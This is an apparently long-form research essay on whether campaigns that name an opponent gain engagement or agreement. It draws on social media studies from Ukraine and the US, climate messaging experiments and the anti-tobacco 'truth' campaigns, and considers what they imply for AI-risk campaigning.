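Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues (2024), in *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, measured hostility more directly, using posts from Ukraine. They first repeated the word count on news pages from the months before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and found a similar but weaker pattern. Each outgroup word was associated with 4% to 23% more engagement, and this association was stronger than for the other kinds of words in three of the four sets of posts.

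They then trained a language model to recognise posts that praised Ukraine or celebrated its unity, and posts that derided Russia or Russians. One hostile post addressed "Russian scumbags", and another thanked a giant turtle for biting a Russian woman in Turkey.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, solidarity posts by pro-Ukrainian news pages got 92% more engagement on Facebook than comparable posts without solidarity. Hostile posts got 1% more than comparable posts without hostility. On Twitter, solidarity posts got 68% more and hostility made no detectable difference. The 92% figure compares posts from the same months. The University of Cambridge's *Solidarity drives online virality in a nation under attack* misreads it as a gain over similar posts from before the invasion, when solidarity was already linked to more engagement than hostility.

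Before the invasion, posts on these pages got more engagement when they mentioned Russia than when they mentioned Ukraine. But posts praising Ukraine got more engagement than posts abusing Russia. Some of the American effect may therefore come from naming an opponent rather than attacking one.

Ukrainians may have tired of posts attacking Russia, which rose from about 10% of these pages' Facebook output to 35%. But solidarity posts also rose, from 15% to 31%, and readers didn't tire of those. Kyrychenko and colleagues couldn't rule out that the platforms were reducing the reach of hostile posts.

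In about 149,000 pro-Ukrainian tweets from users in Ukraine, rather than news pages, solidarity was associated with 14% more engagement and hostility with 7% more, a less stark contrast than 92% against 1%. Kyrychenko and colleagues also chose their two categories after looking through posts that had already done well, so the finding needed a fresh test.

In July 2024, both major US parties had a crisis within eight days. A gunman shot Donald Trump on 13 July, and Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign on 21 July. In the preregistered study *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify 62,118 Facebook posts from 484 partisan accounts. The table shows how much more engagement posts got if they expressed solidarity or hostility.

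| Period in July 2024 | Republican solidarity | Republican hostility | Democratic solidarity | Democratic hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shooting (5–12) | 36% | 43% | 20% | 47% |
| After the shooting (13–20) | 53% | 20% | 3% (may be chance) | 55% |
| After Biden's withdrawal (21–29) | 26% | 51% | 91% | 79% |

Before the shooting, hostile posts got more engagement than posts expressing solidarity in both parties. Solidarity posts overtook them among Republicans after the shooting and among Democrats after Biden withdrew. Marks and colleagues' estimate for hostile posts among Democrats rose from 55% to 79% after the withdrawal, although they write that these posts lost engagement. The rise may be due to chance. Republicans' hostile posts got the most engagement just after Biden withdrew.

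The other party had not clearly caused either crisis. The gunman's politics were unclear, and both Democrats and Republicans had urged Biden to step aside. People seem to rally around their group when it is threatened, whoever caused the threat. This fits Weisel and Zultan's games, where groups under threat contributed most when the instructions compared the groups as wholes.

But the groups in these studies already had opponents, since Ukraine had been invaded and the American parties were rivals. The studies show that such groups can spread their message by praising themselves, so a post can succeed without being hostile. Like the laboratory games, the studies can't show how a group without an enemy or rival would do.

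### Does hostile wording cause the effect?

All the figures so far are correlations. A scandal, for example, may both make people want to share a story and lead the writer to name the culprit. In that case, naming the culprit might not increase sharing.

Experiments with headlines address part of this problem. Upworthy, an American website that specialised in viral stories, used to write several headlines for the same story and show each reader one at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) describes an archive of about 105,000 of these headlines, which readers saw more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. Because the story stays the same, a difference in clicks must come from the headline or from chance.

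In a 2025 preprint, *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues analysed 43,932 headlines from the archive. Negative wording about an outgroup raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negative wording about an ingroup. Across the whole archive, readers clicked on roughly 154 of every 10,000 headlines they saw, so a 14.1% rise would bring that to about 176.

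This is the best evidence here that attacking an outgroup causes people to pay attention, but it has two limits. Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so a headline that blamed an outgroup may also have been more specific or more surprising than the alternatives. The evidence also concerns clicks, which nobody else sees, rather than shares. Robertson and her colleagues had found that angry wording made no difference to clicks, although earlier researchers had linked anger to sharing. Robertson suggested in an interview that people may have different motives for what they share in public and what they read in private (Dolan, 2024, *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*).

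Upworthy's results may not carry over to other outlets either. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, another preprint, reports that negative language had no average effect in more than 150,000 headline tests across 398 news platforms. In accompanying experiments with 8,369 people, readers who wanted credible information tended to see such language as manipulative and engaged with it less. These tests covered negative language in general rather than attacks on outgroups, but they are still relevant to anyone asking the public to believe an unfamiliar warning.

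### What the ranking algorithm adds

On most platforms, an algorithm largely determines which posts people see, typically by predicting which ones a user will react to and putting those first. A post that provokes reactions is shown to more people, which brings more reactions, so how far it spreads depends on the platform's ranking as well as on readers' choices. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, Facebook in early 2018 gave angry and some other reactions five times the weight of a like, and by 2020 it had cut the weight of anger to zero. Many of the posts Rathje and colleagues studied come from the years in between. Ranking by angry reactions can't be the whole explanation, though, because they found a similar outgroup effect on Twitter.

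Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, separated the choices of Twitter's algorithm from those of its users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each person, the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection contained modestly more hostility to political outgroups, by 0.24 standard deviations. The difference in anger among political tweets was much larger, at 0.75. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, also found that Twitter favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

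Milli and colleagues then asked the users which tweets they wanted to see. The users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the newest ones. But when the researchers put together a feed from the tweets each person said they wanted, attacks on that person's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So people don't seem to mind hostility much when it is aimed at the other side.

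A reaction can also mean disagreement. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. Users' likes and reposts matched their stated values. Their replies matched much less closely, and Democrats tended to reply to posts expressing values at odds with their own. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A post can therefore spread widely because people are arguing with it, and a campaigner who sees only the total number of reactions may mistake that for support.

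The people who react are also an unusual group. In *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026) found that users who were hostile online tended to be more interested in politics, know more about it and take part in it more. Those who were both hostile and politically engaged also posted more often. They might be useful to a campaign that needs volunteers, but the campaign can learn little from their shares about the larger number of people who read and never post.

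Hostile posts have some effect on the people who see them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) moved such posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the presidential campaign. This shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. But colder feelings towards an opponent do not necessarily mean more agreement with a cause.

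### A cause that has no side yet

A campaign that depends on social media can expect some benefit from naming an opponent, especially one its audience already knows and dislikes. Most of the American evidence comes from accounts with this kind of audience. There are signs of a similar effect elsewhere. *Negative, group-oriented, and dominance-oriented sentiment are the primary content determinants of engagement* (2025) reports that negative and group-oriented content also drove engagement for 140 trusted news accounts on X, but these accounts too write about groups their readers already recognise.

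For campaigners on AI risk, naming an AI company might help a message spread less than the word "leftist" does on Fox News. The effect could be closer to that of naming an obscure congressman, which was less than half as large. Campaigners would also have to make people dislike the company before that dislike could help their message spread, and none of these studies measured how hard that is.

A new cause can't easily replace attacks with appeals to solidarity, because it has few members to praise. "Glory to Ukraine" moves people who already think of themselves as Ukrainian. Campaigners for a new cause could instead address people as parents, nurses or Texans, and present the danger as a threat to that group. This seems worth trying given the American and Ukrainian results, though a sudden invasion or shooting is a very different threat from one that experts expect in the future.

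Who posts a message may matter more than either choice. ControlAI got a 200-fold gain in views from a paid YouTube creator. If each outgroup word multiplies a post's shares by 1.67, the post would need more than ten such words to get the same gain in shares, though views and shares aren't strictly comparable.

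## Do messages that name an opponent win more agreement?

Studies of sharing can't show whether naming an opponent changes anyone's mind, because people may share a post they already agree with. Several teams have tested this in experiments on climate change, a cause with well-known opponents in the oil industry and politics.

### Doctors who name an opponent

Kotcher, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *Calling attention to opponents of climate action in climate and health messaging*, ran the most direct test. In February 2022 they surveyed 2,201 American adults, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population, and put each person at random into one of five groups. One group read no message. The other four read a warning from "concerned health professionals" about what climate change does to people's health:

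- One group read the warning alone.
- One also read that fossil-fuel chief executives and their lobbyists oppose climate action.
- One also read that politicians oppose it.
- One read about both the executives and the politicians.

The effect of naming an opponent is the difference in support between people who read the health warning with an opponent and people who read the warning alone. Suppose support for a climate policy averaged 60 out of 100 among people who read nothing, 64 among those who read the warning alone, and 66 among those who also read about an opponent. A campaigner could truthfully say that the message with an opponent raised support by six points, but four of those points would come from the warning and only two from naming the opponent.

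Naming an opponent did help on this stricter comparison. People who read about one were more engaged with the issue, more supportive of policies to cut emissions, and more willing to speak up for those policies than people who read a warning without one. The version that named both executives and politicians tended to do best.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Other research suggests they are unlikely to be large. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, a 2025 experiment with 935 climate sceptics, reading one newspaper article on climate change moved people's overall attitudes by 0.072 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). That would move someone from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 53rd.

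It is also hard to know which part of the added text had the effect. A sentence about executives who block climate action gives readers someone to oppose, but it also explains why a problem that doctors consider urgent remains unsolved. Some readers may have wanted that explanation more than an enemy. Having another group read a passage of the same length about an impersonal obstacle, such as the cost of replacing power stations, could have helped separate the two effects. The doctors also named their opponents without abusing them.

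Kotcher and colleagues found that people trusted health professionals more after reading any of the four messages than after reading nothing. This may reassure doctors who worry that naming an opponent would lose them the public's trust. A messaging guide from MSCCH (2025), an American consortium of medical societies that campaigns on climate and health, makes a stronger claim, that audiences trusted doctors more when they named opponents. The abstract of the Kotcher study supports only the weaker claim that people trusted doctors more after reading a message that named opponents than after reading no message.

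### Who changed their minds

The political blog Daily Kos, in *Doctor's Orders* (2023), quotes a passage from the paper reporting that naming any of the opponents increased support for climate policy among conservatives. Naming both oil company executives and politicians worked best for this group on every outcome. Moderates barely changed. Among liberals, naming politicians weakened the message's effect.

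This may be partly because liberals already tend to support climate policy strongly, so their survey scores have much less room to rise than conservatives' scores. That can't explain why naming politicians made the message less effective for liberals. They may have heard the accusation many times before, or it may have made them less hopeful that anything would change.

The sample sizes are also a reason for caution. If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 440 people, and two groups that size have to differ by roughly 0.13 standard deviations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If a third of each group was conservative, the comparison among conservatives involved about 150 people on each side, and the difference would have to be roughly 0.23 standard deviations. Chance is therefore much more likely to produce a difference of a given size in part of the sample than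 in the whole, so the split by ideology needs replication more than the main finding does.

MSCCH stresses that the approach names no political party, although Daily Kos describes the result as if the doctors had told Republicans that their own elected officials were in the pay of oil companies. A conservative reader who hears about politicians and lobbyists can picture whichever politicians he already distrusts. A real campaign would struggle to stay this vague, since journalists would ask which politicians it meant.

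### What a party label does

In *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, McConnell (2022) tested how people rate a policy when they can tell which party is behind it. Democrats in Congress had introduced the Green New Deal in 2019 as a programme of climate measures, jobs and social spending. Between February and April 2021, McConnell surveyed 1,203 people in rural parts of eleven western states. Everyone read about a policy to cut greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure, and rated it from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely supportive). One group saw the name "Green New Deal", a second didn't, and a third saw the name after a sentence about the water shortages, wildfires and heatwaves that climate change would bring to the West.

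| Average support, from 1 to 7 | Democrats | Republicans | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 6.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| "Green New Deal" | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| "Green New Deal" and local dangers | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, McConnell found that the name alone lowered support by 0.64 points. She divides this by 7 and reports it as 9.1 percentage points. This measures the fall in average support, which could come from many people becoming slightly less supportive, rather than the share of people who changed sides. The drop was largest among Republicans, at 0.93 points, and among Democrats it may be due to chance. Mentioning local dangers made no clear difference. Only 0.9% of the people McConnell's team tried to reach completed the survey, but this affects the comparison between wordings less than the average levels of support, because she assigned the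 wording at random.

The name "Green New Deal" lowered support because Republicans recognised it as the other side's idea, even though it doesn't accuse anybody. In Kotcher and colleagues' experiment, the opponents were executives and unspecified politicians, and conservatives became more supportive. Together, the two results suggest that conservatives will accept a message with an opponent as long as the opponent isn't their own party.

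Borrowing a party's language may not win over even its own voters. In a Swedish survey experiment, Engstrom (2026) matched arguments from political debates and party manifestos to people's politics, but this didn't raise support for climate policies. Left-leaning voters who read a left-green argument supported the policies less than those who read a neutral one, perhaps because they felt pressured.

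### When dislike of companies counts against a rule

People on both the left and the right distrust big companies, so these seem safer to name as an opponent than a political party. But people who want to defeat a regulation can use that distrust too. Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025), in *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, cite a 2022 Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans viewed small businesses positively and only 46% viewed large ones positively. They suspected that people would turn against climate rules if they thought the rules drove small companies out of business while big ones coped easily.

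Two thousand Americans took a survey in February 2023. One group of 800 read that new emissions rules would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies and would harm large ones less. Another 800 read that the rules would be especially costly for companies that pollute heavily. The remaining 400 read nothing. Everybody then rated new climate regulations on a seven-point scale.

People who read about struggling small firms supported the regulations less than people who read about struggling polluters. The gap was 0.57 points among those with a colder view of big corporations and 0.31 among those with a warmer view, though the difference between these gaps was statistically significant only after Menon and colleagues controlled for other characteristics. When they divided people by their view of fossil-fuel companies instead, the gap was 0.74 points among those who disliked the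 industry and 0.17 among those who liked it. Some of the 0.74 may come from the text about struggling polluters, which assured people who dislike oil companies that polluters would pay.

However, people who read that polluters would bear the costs were only slightly more supportive than people who read nothing, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Menon and colleagues suggest that most people already assumed this would happen. But support clearly fell when people read that big firms would get off lightly. The researchers conclude that "broad brush condemnation of big business" may not help the left to achieve its climate goals.

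The study shows how opponents could use a campaign's attack on companies against the campaign. If campaigners spent years persuading the public to distrust the largest AI companies, those companies' allies could argue that a safety law would put start-ups out of business without affecting the largest companies. A campaign that names companies would need an answer to this argument, such as an exemption for small firms. The study doesn't show that attacking companies backfires, because neither of its texts named a villain.

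Stories of corporate evasion can also make people cynical about the policy itself. Someone who learns that companies dodge the rules may want stricter ones, or may decide that the whole system is rigged. In *Narratives on the Distributional Impact of Climate Policy Can Fuel Populism*, Gettins and Meister (2025) gave about 1,600 people in Germany different accounts of who bears the costs of climate policy, including one in which businesses can get around it. They found that accounts of this kind can feed populist attitudes.

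*Political populism, responsiveness, and public support for climate mitigation* (2020) found that blaming political elites did not consistently raise or lower support for climate policies. The researchers had expected blame to lower support, because elites make those policies. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2018. Some read that political elites serve themselves, others read that elites care about what citizens need, and a control group read neither. Half of the texts were about politics in general and half were about climate policy. People who read that elites listen to citizens on climate did become more concerned, more supportive of climate policy and more willing to pay for it, by about 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations.

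The politicians in that study were the *target*, because only they could adopt the policy. A campaign that wants a government to act may gain more by convincing people that the government can be trusted to act well than by attacking it. This is another problem for acylhalide's plan to make governments part of the outgroup.

Campaigners can also blame something other than a person or a company. The Rockefeller Foundation reports from its own message tests that calling the root cause of climate change "pollution" made the problem feel 10–20% more solvable and reduced polarisation. It also reports that a message built on its three principles, one of which was to make the cause concrete in this way, raised support by at least 9 points in every country it tested. These figures come from a campaigning body and don't compare "pollution" with a named company, but they suggest that an impersonal enemy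 can be enough to win agreement.

### Does climate change have villains?

Some environmentalists think that blaming oil companies is a mistake even where it persuades people. *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* (2023), an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an American research centre that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, points out that governments own about 80% of the world's oil reserves and 60% of its gas reserves, and control 14 of the 20 largest oil and gas companies. Poorer countries also burn more fossil fuel than rich ones (302 exajoules in 2019, against 187 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries). And until recently there was little to replace fossil fuels with, and punishing Exxon in 1990 would not have made solar panels cheap. Solar electricity cost close to $400 per megawatt-hour in 2010 and about $70 when the essay appeared.

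The essay accepts that Exxon funded groups that denied climate science and lobbied to emphasise uncertainty. It also says that companies that obstruct policy deserve to be exposed and punished. But it criticises campaigners for treating this misconduct as the main cause of climate change, and then fighting pipelines when they could be helping to build alternatives.

People who document corporate deception reply that the companies wanted delay. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decades of Deceit* (2025) draws on dozens of internal industry documents to argue that companies knew about the danger and deceived the public to protect their profits. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the industry's propaganda, quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee a 1991 strategy by coal and utility companies to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". A leaked 1998 plan, which Exxon and Chevron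 helped write, defined victory as average citizens and the media recognising uncertainties in climate science.

Researchers disagree about whether this worked on the public. The Breakthrough Institute cites the political scientists Dominik Stecula and Eric Merkley, who found little evidence that the denial campaign reached ordinary people, although they thought it may have influenced Republican politicians. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *America Misled* (2023) argues that such disinformation reduces public understanding, lowers support for action and divides people along party lines. Both could be partly right. If the industry influenced Republican politicians and Republican voters followed them, companies could have shifted public opinion without the public seeing their advertisements.

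For a campaigner, though, the two sides are partly arguing about different roles. The Breakthrough Institute denies that oil companies are the main villain, while Supran's documents show that they were opponents. Kotcher and colleagues' messages claimed only that the companies were opponents, which would be true even if every fact in the Breakthrough Institute's essay were correct.

The essay also offers some evidence that blame failed politically, since Americans kept electing Republicans and buying petrol from Exxon, though they might have done more of both without the campaign. In the Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), 63% of registered voters wanted fossil-fuel companies to pay for the damage from global warming, while 75% wanted to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant and 88% wanted to fund better soil practices on farms. These policies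 differ in too many ways for the gap to show that naming a company reduces support.

### One reading and years of campaigning

In all of these experiments, people read a short text and answer questions, usually within minutes. Campaigners hope that people will still hold the view when a vote comes, perhaps years later. Repeatedly naming an opponent might strengthen the effect, or people might tire of it, as liberals may have with attacks on politicians.

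Answering a survey question also doesn't require people to give anything up. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) compared many well-known messages in one large experiment. None of them increased donations to environmental causes, though several changed attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans. Even the most influential message, which stressed that scientists agree, moved beliefs by only a few percentage points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*. The study's lead researcher, Jan Voelkel, said that short messages "do not permanently fix the problem".

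In another large study, Stanford researchers tested how 17 approaches affected 31,324 Americans' willingness to act with others, and found that positive messages did most to encourage it (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, The Stanford Daily, 2026). This counts somewhat against the idea that people need an enemy before they will act, although a positive message can also name an opponent.

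Surveys may understate or exaggerate a campaign's effect. The 2020 study of attacks on elites warns that a paragraph in a survey is much weaker than real political messages, which people encounter repeatedly and from sources they know. It also cites a review that found that survey experiments on environmental messages tend to report too many significant effects.

The opponent named in a survey can't reply, but real companies advertise, lobby and fund research. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *New study examines fossil fuel industry communication and its public impacts* describes a search for every peer-reviewed study from 1988 to 2025 on how fossil-fuel companies talk about climate change or how the public responds. The search found only 64. Companies commonly presented themselves as essential to economic growth and shifted responsibility for climate action away from themselves.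 A fairer test of naming an opponent would also show people the company's reply.

Support for the Green New Deal shows how quickly an early survey can go out of date. In December 2018, when few people had heard of the proposal, 81% of registered voters supported it, including 57% of conservative Republicans. By April 2019, after four months of public argument, 59% of voters had heard of it and Republican support had fallen sharply. Anti-tobacco advertising provides better evidence of long-term effects, because campaigners attacked the industry for long enough to see whether people stopped smoking.

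## Did blaming the tobacco industry reduce smoking?

Campaigners spent decades warning people that smoking would kill them before some began to talk mainly about the companies that sell cigarettes. Health researchers call this strategy *industry denormalisation*, which means presenting an industry's conduct as the cause of a harm so that people stop seeing the industry as an ordinary business. An advertisement about a cigarette company's lies is one example. Denormalising smoking itself, for instance by banning it in restaurants, is a different strategy that doesn't require blaming anyone.

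The best-measured campaigns that blamed the tobacco industry were both called "truth". Florida started the first in 1998, and a national foundation started the other in 2000.

### A rebellion against the companies

Florida paid for its campaign with the tobacco industry's money. In 1997 the companies settled a lawsuit by agreeing to pay the state $11.3 billion. Hicks, who ran the agency that made the advertisements, writes in *The strategy behind Florida's “truth” campaign* that the settlement provided $200 million for a two-year programme against youth smoking.

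According to the Communication Initiative's *Truth Anti-Smoking Campaign*, the campaign's organisers reviewed earlier campaigns and concluded that teenagers already knew smoking was bad for them but still saw it as rebellious. So they tried to turn that rebellion against the tobacco companies by showing teenagers that adults were manipulating them into smoking. Teenagers helped develop the advertisements and appeared in them. The campaign included 33 television commercials, a 13-city train tour with concerts, free T-shirts and an organisation called Students Working Against Tobacco.

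At first, a clause in the settlement barred the organisers from attacking the industry directly. They targeted tobacco's supporters in advertising and publishing instead, and got a good deal of national press coverage. The National Cancer Institute (2020) lists such settlement restrictions among the industry's ways of weakening campaigns, along with lobbying and efforts to divert the campaigns' funding.

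Within about two years, according to Hicks, the share of pupils who had used tobacco in the past 30 days fell from 18.5% to 11.1% in middle schools and from 27.4% to 22.6% in high schools. The Communication Initiative reports larger falls in cigarette smoking over much the same period, to 8.6% in middle schools and 20.9% in high schools. Smoking was also falling elsewhere, so the comparison with other states matters more. *Confirming 'truth'* (Niederdeppe, Farrelly and Haviland, 2004) reports that Florida teenagers smoked substantially less than other American teenagers by the winter of 2001–02, although the rates had been comparable before the campaign.

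The national campaign also grew out of a settlement, this time between the companies and 46 states. The settlement set up the American Legacy Foundation, which launched "truth" nationwide in February 2000. In its best-known commercial, "Body Bags", young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters, one for each American whom tobacco killed that day.

### What happened to smoking

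A national campaign is hard to evaluate because there is no equivalent country without it for comparison. *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) instead compared smoking across 210 television markets, some of which received far more "truth" advertising than others. It used annual surveys of about 50,000 pupils in grades 8, 10 and 12, from 1997 to 2002. Smoking fell fastest in the markets with the most advertising, as we would expect if the campaign worked.

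Smoking among these pupils fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates prevention programmes, reports the researchers' estimate that it would have fallen to 19.6% without the "truth" campaign. By that estimate, the campaign accounted for 1.6 points of the 7.3-point fall (about 22%), or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. Cheryl Healton, who co-wrote the study, was president of the foundation that ran the campaign.

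Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, analyzed yearly interviews with 8,904 adolescents from 1997, when they were 12 to 17, until 2004. Those who lived where the campaign advertised more were less likely to start smoking. The relative risk was 0.80 for an extra 10,000 "gross rating points", or an average of 100 more viewings per teenager.

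The researchers estimate that, of 1,000 people who reach the age of 20 without having smoked, 85 would start at that age without the campaign and 68 would start with it. The campaign therefore stops 17 people from starting, which is a 20% lower risk (68/85 = 0.80). The 20% applies only to the 85 who would have started, because the other 915 would not have started in either case.

Small differences like this add up across the country over several years. Farrelly and colleagues estimate that the campaign had stopped about 450,000 adolescents from trying smoking by 2004. One cigarette was enough to count as trying. Some of the 450,000 would have smoked once and never again, so the number of lifelong smokers prevented must be lower.

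The places that saw more of the advertising were not chosen at random. If the commercials reached rural areas less often, and rural teenagers smoked more anyway, the campaign would look effective even if it did nothing. The 2009 study adjusted for this, as well as for cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, but such adjustments can miss other differences between places.

*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) describes the one attempt at a proper experiment, in which researchers randomly chose some of seven communities to receive extra "truth" advertising. They found no significant differences between the communities in smoking-related outcomes. But teenagers in the communities with extra advertising were only slightly more likely to have noticed the campaign, so the experiment can't tell us much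 about what happens when people do notice it.

*Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) tracked youth smoking after Florida cut its campaign, using surveys of about 1,800 young people each. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over. If the campaign's end caused the rise, teenagers who had learned to distrust the companies did not pass that distrust on to the next group, and campaigners would have to keep funding campaigns to maintain it.

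### Philip Morris tells teenagers not to smoke

From 1998 to 2002 the cigarette company Philip Morris ran a rival campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke". Its commercials generally showed wholesome teenagers explaining why they had decided not to smoke. The commercials didn't blame anyone or mention addiction or long-term damage to health.

Davis and colleagues compared the two campaigns using 16,327 pupils who completed surveys in 2000, 2001 and 2002. The table compares pupils who often saw each campaign with pupils who rarely or never did. Each row leaves out pupils who already fitted its description at the start.

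| Outcome by the last survey | Often saw "truth" | Often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to smoke soon | 52% lower odds | 76% higher odds |
| Had smoked in the past 30 days | 25% lower odds | 19% higher odds (may be chance) |
| Had smoked on at least 20 of the past 30 days | 27% lower odds | 7% higher odds (may be chance) |

These results rely on what pupils remembered, and a teenager who already dislikes smoking may be more likely to remember an advertisement against it. More than half of the pupils also left the study before the last survey, though the researchers weighted the results to allow for this.

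The table is an imperfect test of whether a campaign needs a villain, because Philip Morris, which ran the villain-free campaign, had no obvious reason to want its commercials to work. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* (2025) reports that industry documents show the company's prevention campaigns were mainly a public relations exercise, and that companies tracked press coverage and their own image rather than youth smoking. A fairer comparison would use a villain-free campaign run by people who wanted teenagers to stop smoking.

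*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002), a report for the foundation, gives a hint of how such a campaign might have done. The researchers sorted anti-smoking commercials by message and asked young people what they thought of them. Commercials about the industry's manipulation did better than those about refusing a cigarette or about short-term health effects. So did commercials about long-term health effects, which don't need a villain.

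### Studies that disagreed

In *Tobacco industry denormalisation as a tobacco control intervention*, Malone, Grundy and Bero (2012) reviewed 60 articles from 56 studies, all published by the end of 2010. They concluded that denormalising the industry reduces smoking among young people, stops some from starting and makes more smokers intend to quit. They called the evidence robust, but two-thirds of the studies surveyed people without following them over time, and the foundation that ran the national campaign had funded at least 12 of the evaluations of that campaign.

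The clearest contrary evidence came from three randomised trials in which researchers showed teenagers different kinds of anti-smoking advertisement and then asked whether they intended to smoke. Advertisements about industry manipulation did not reduce that intention in any of the trials. In one trial, with high-school pupils in Virginia, advertisements portraying smokers' lives as miserable did reduce it.

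Malone and colleagues reply that a brief showing is a poor substitute for years of exposure. Only 34% of participants in the Virginia trial correctly identified the theme of the anti-industry advertisements. The kind of advertisement that worked was also the only kind that pupils said they had seen before. In one study that did support anti-industry advertisements, college students who saw them were twice as likely to intend to quit as those who saw advertisements about social norms.

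This is a reasonable defence of the campaigns, but it makes it harder to tell how much the villain contributed. The trials varied the theme and found little effect. The studies of long exposure did find an effect, but they measured the "truth" campaign as a whole. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, in which some regions get several years of a campaign with a villain and others get an equally good campaign without one.

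Malone and colleagues also argue that the industry's aggressive response shows that denormalisation threatens it, an inference they call the "scream test". This is weak evidence, because a company would object to advertisements calling it a liar whether or not they stopped anyone from smoking.

Later research is mixed too. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021) examined national samples of high school seniors taken between 2001 and 2015. Those living in areas with more anti-smoking advertising at 18 were no less likely to start smoking over the next year or two. However, the measure of advertising combined "truth" with state campaigns, and people who have reached 18 without smoking may need the least persuading.

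*Effects of a Social Media Intervention on Vaping Intentions* (2024) describes a randomised experiment with anti-vaping posts. The posts lowered current vapers' opinion of the industry and made them less inclined to keep vaping, but had no significant effect on the sample as a whole.

### Was it the villain?

The argument that blaming the industry reduced smoking rests mainly on what people believed about tobacco companies. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which young adults had 1.6 times the odds of agreeing that cigarette companies lie if they lived in a state with an aggressive anti-industry campaign. People with negative beliefs about the companies also tended to have negative attitudes to them, and people with those attitudes had generally moved less far towards regular smoking. We would expect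 this pattern if blame worked, but smoking may also affect beliefs, because smokers have a reason to think better of the companies they buy from.

Learning about the companies might also discourage smoking for reasons that have little to do with hostility. *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages* (2024) connects anti-industry campaigns with inoculation theory, which holds that people resist persuasion better if they have already heard the counterarguments. A teenager who knows why a cigarette advertisement features a cowboy may ignore it without being angry at the people who made it.

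"truth" also changed beliefs about the danger of smoking. Davis and colleagues found that, among pupils who had tried smoking or were open to it, those who often saw the campaign had 29% higher odds of thinking that companies try to get young people to smoke than those who rarely saw it. They had about 2.6 times the odds of thinking that a pack a day is harmful. Among these teenagers, the campaign's main target, seeing it was therefore more strongly linked to beliefs about health than to beliefs about the companies.

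"Body Bags" shows why these things are hard to separate. The commercial has a striking fact about deaths, a group of confident young people doing something that would annoy adults, and a villain whose headquarters are in the picture. The foundation also marketed "truth" as a brand, like Nike or Sprite, that teenagers would want to belong to. A teenager could have liked the campaign for this ingroup solidarity alone.

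The timing also makes it hard to credit attacks on the industry alone for the decline in smoking. Government surveys found that about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about a quarter in 1990, the year California began broadcasting its attacks on the industry. Most of that fall came while campaigners were talking mainly about health. Teenage smoking offers stronger support for blaming the industry, because tobacco use among high-school pupils rose by a third in the six years to 1997, to more than 36%, even though teenagers knew the risks.

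Youth smoking had started falling before the national campaign, though. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supports "truth", dates the peak to the mid-1990s. CrimeSolutions reports that smoking in the three grades fell by 36% between 1997 and 2002, which implies a rate of about 28% in 1997. Nearly three points of that ten-percentage-point drop had therefore happened by 1999, before the first national commercial. The decline did speed up afterwards, from 3.2% a year to 6.8% by CrimeSolutions' figures. Calculating from the start and end rates gives steeper falls of about 5% and 11% a year, but the pace roughly doubled either way.

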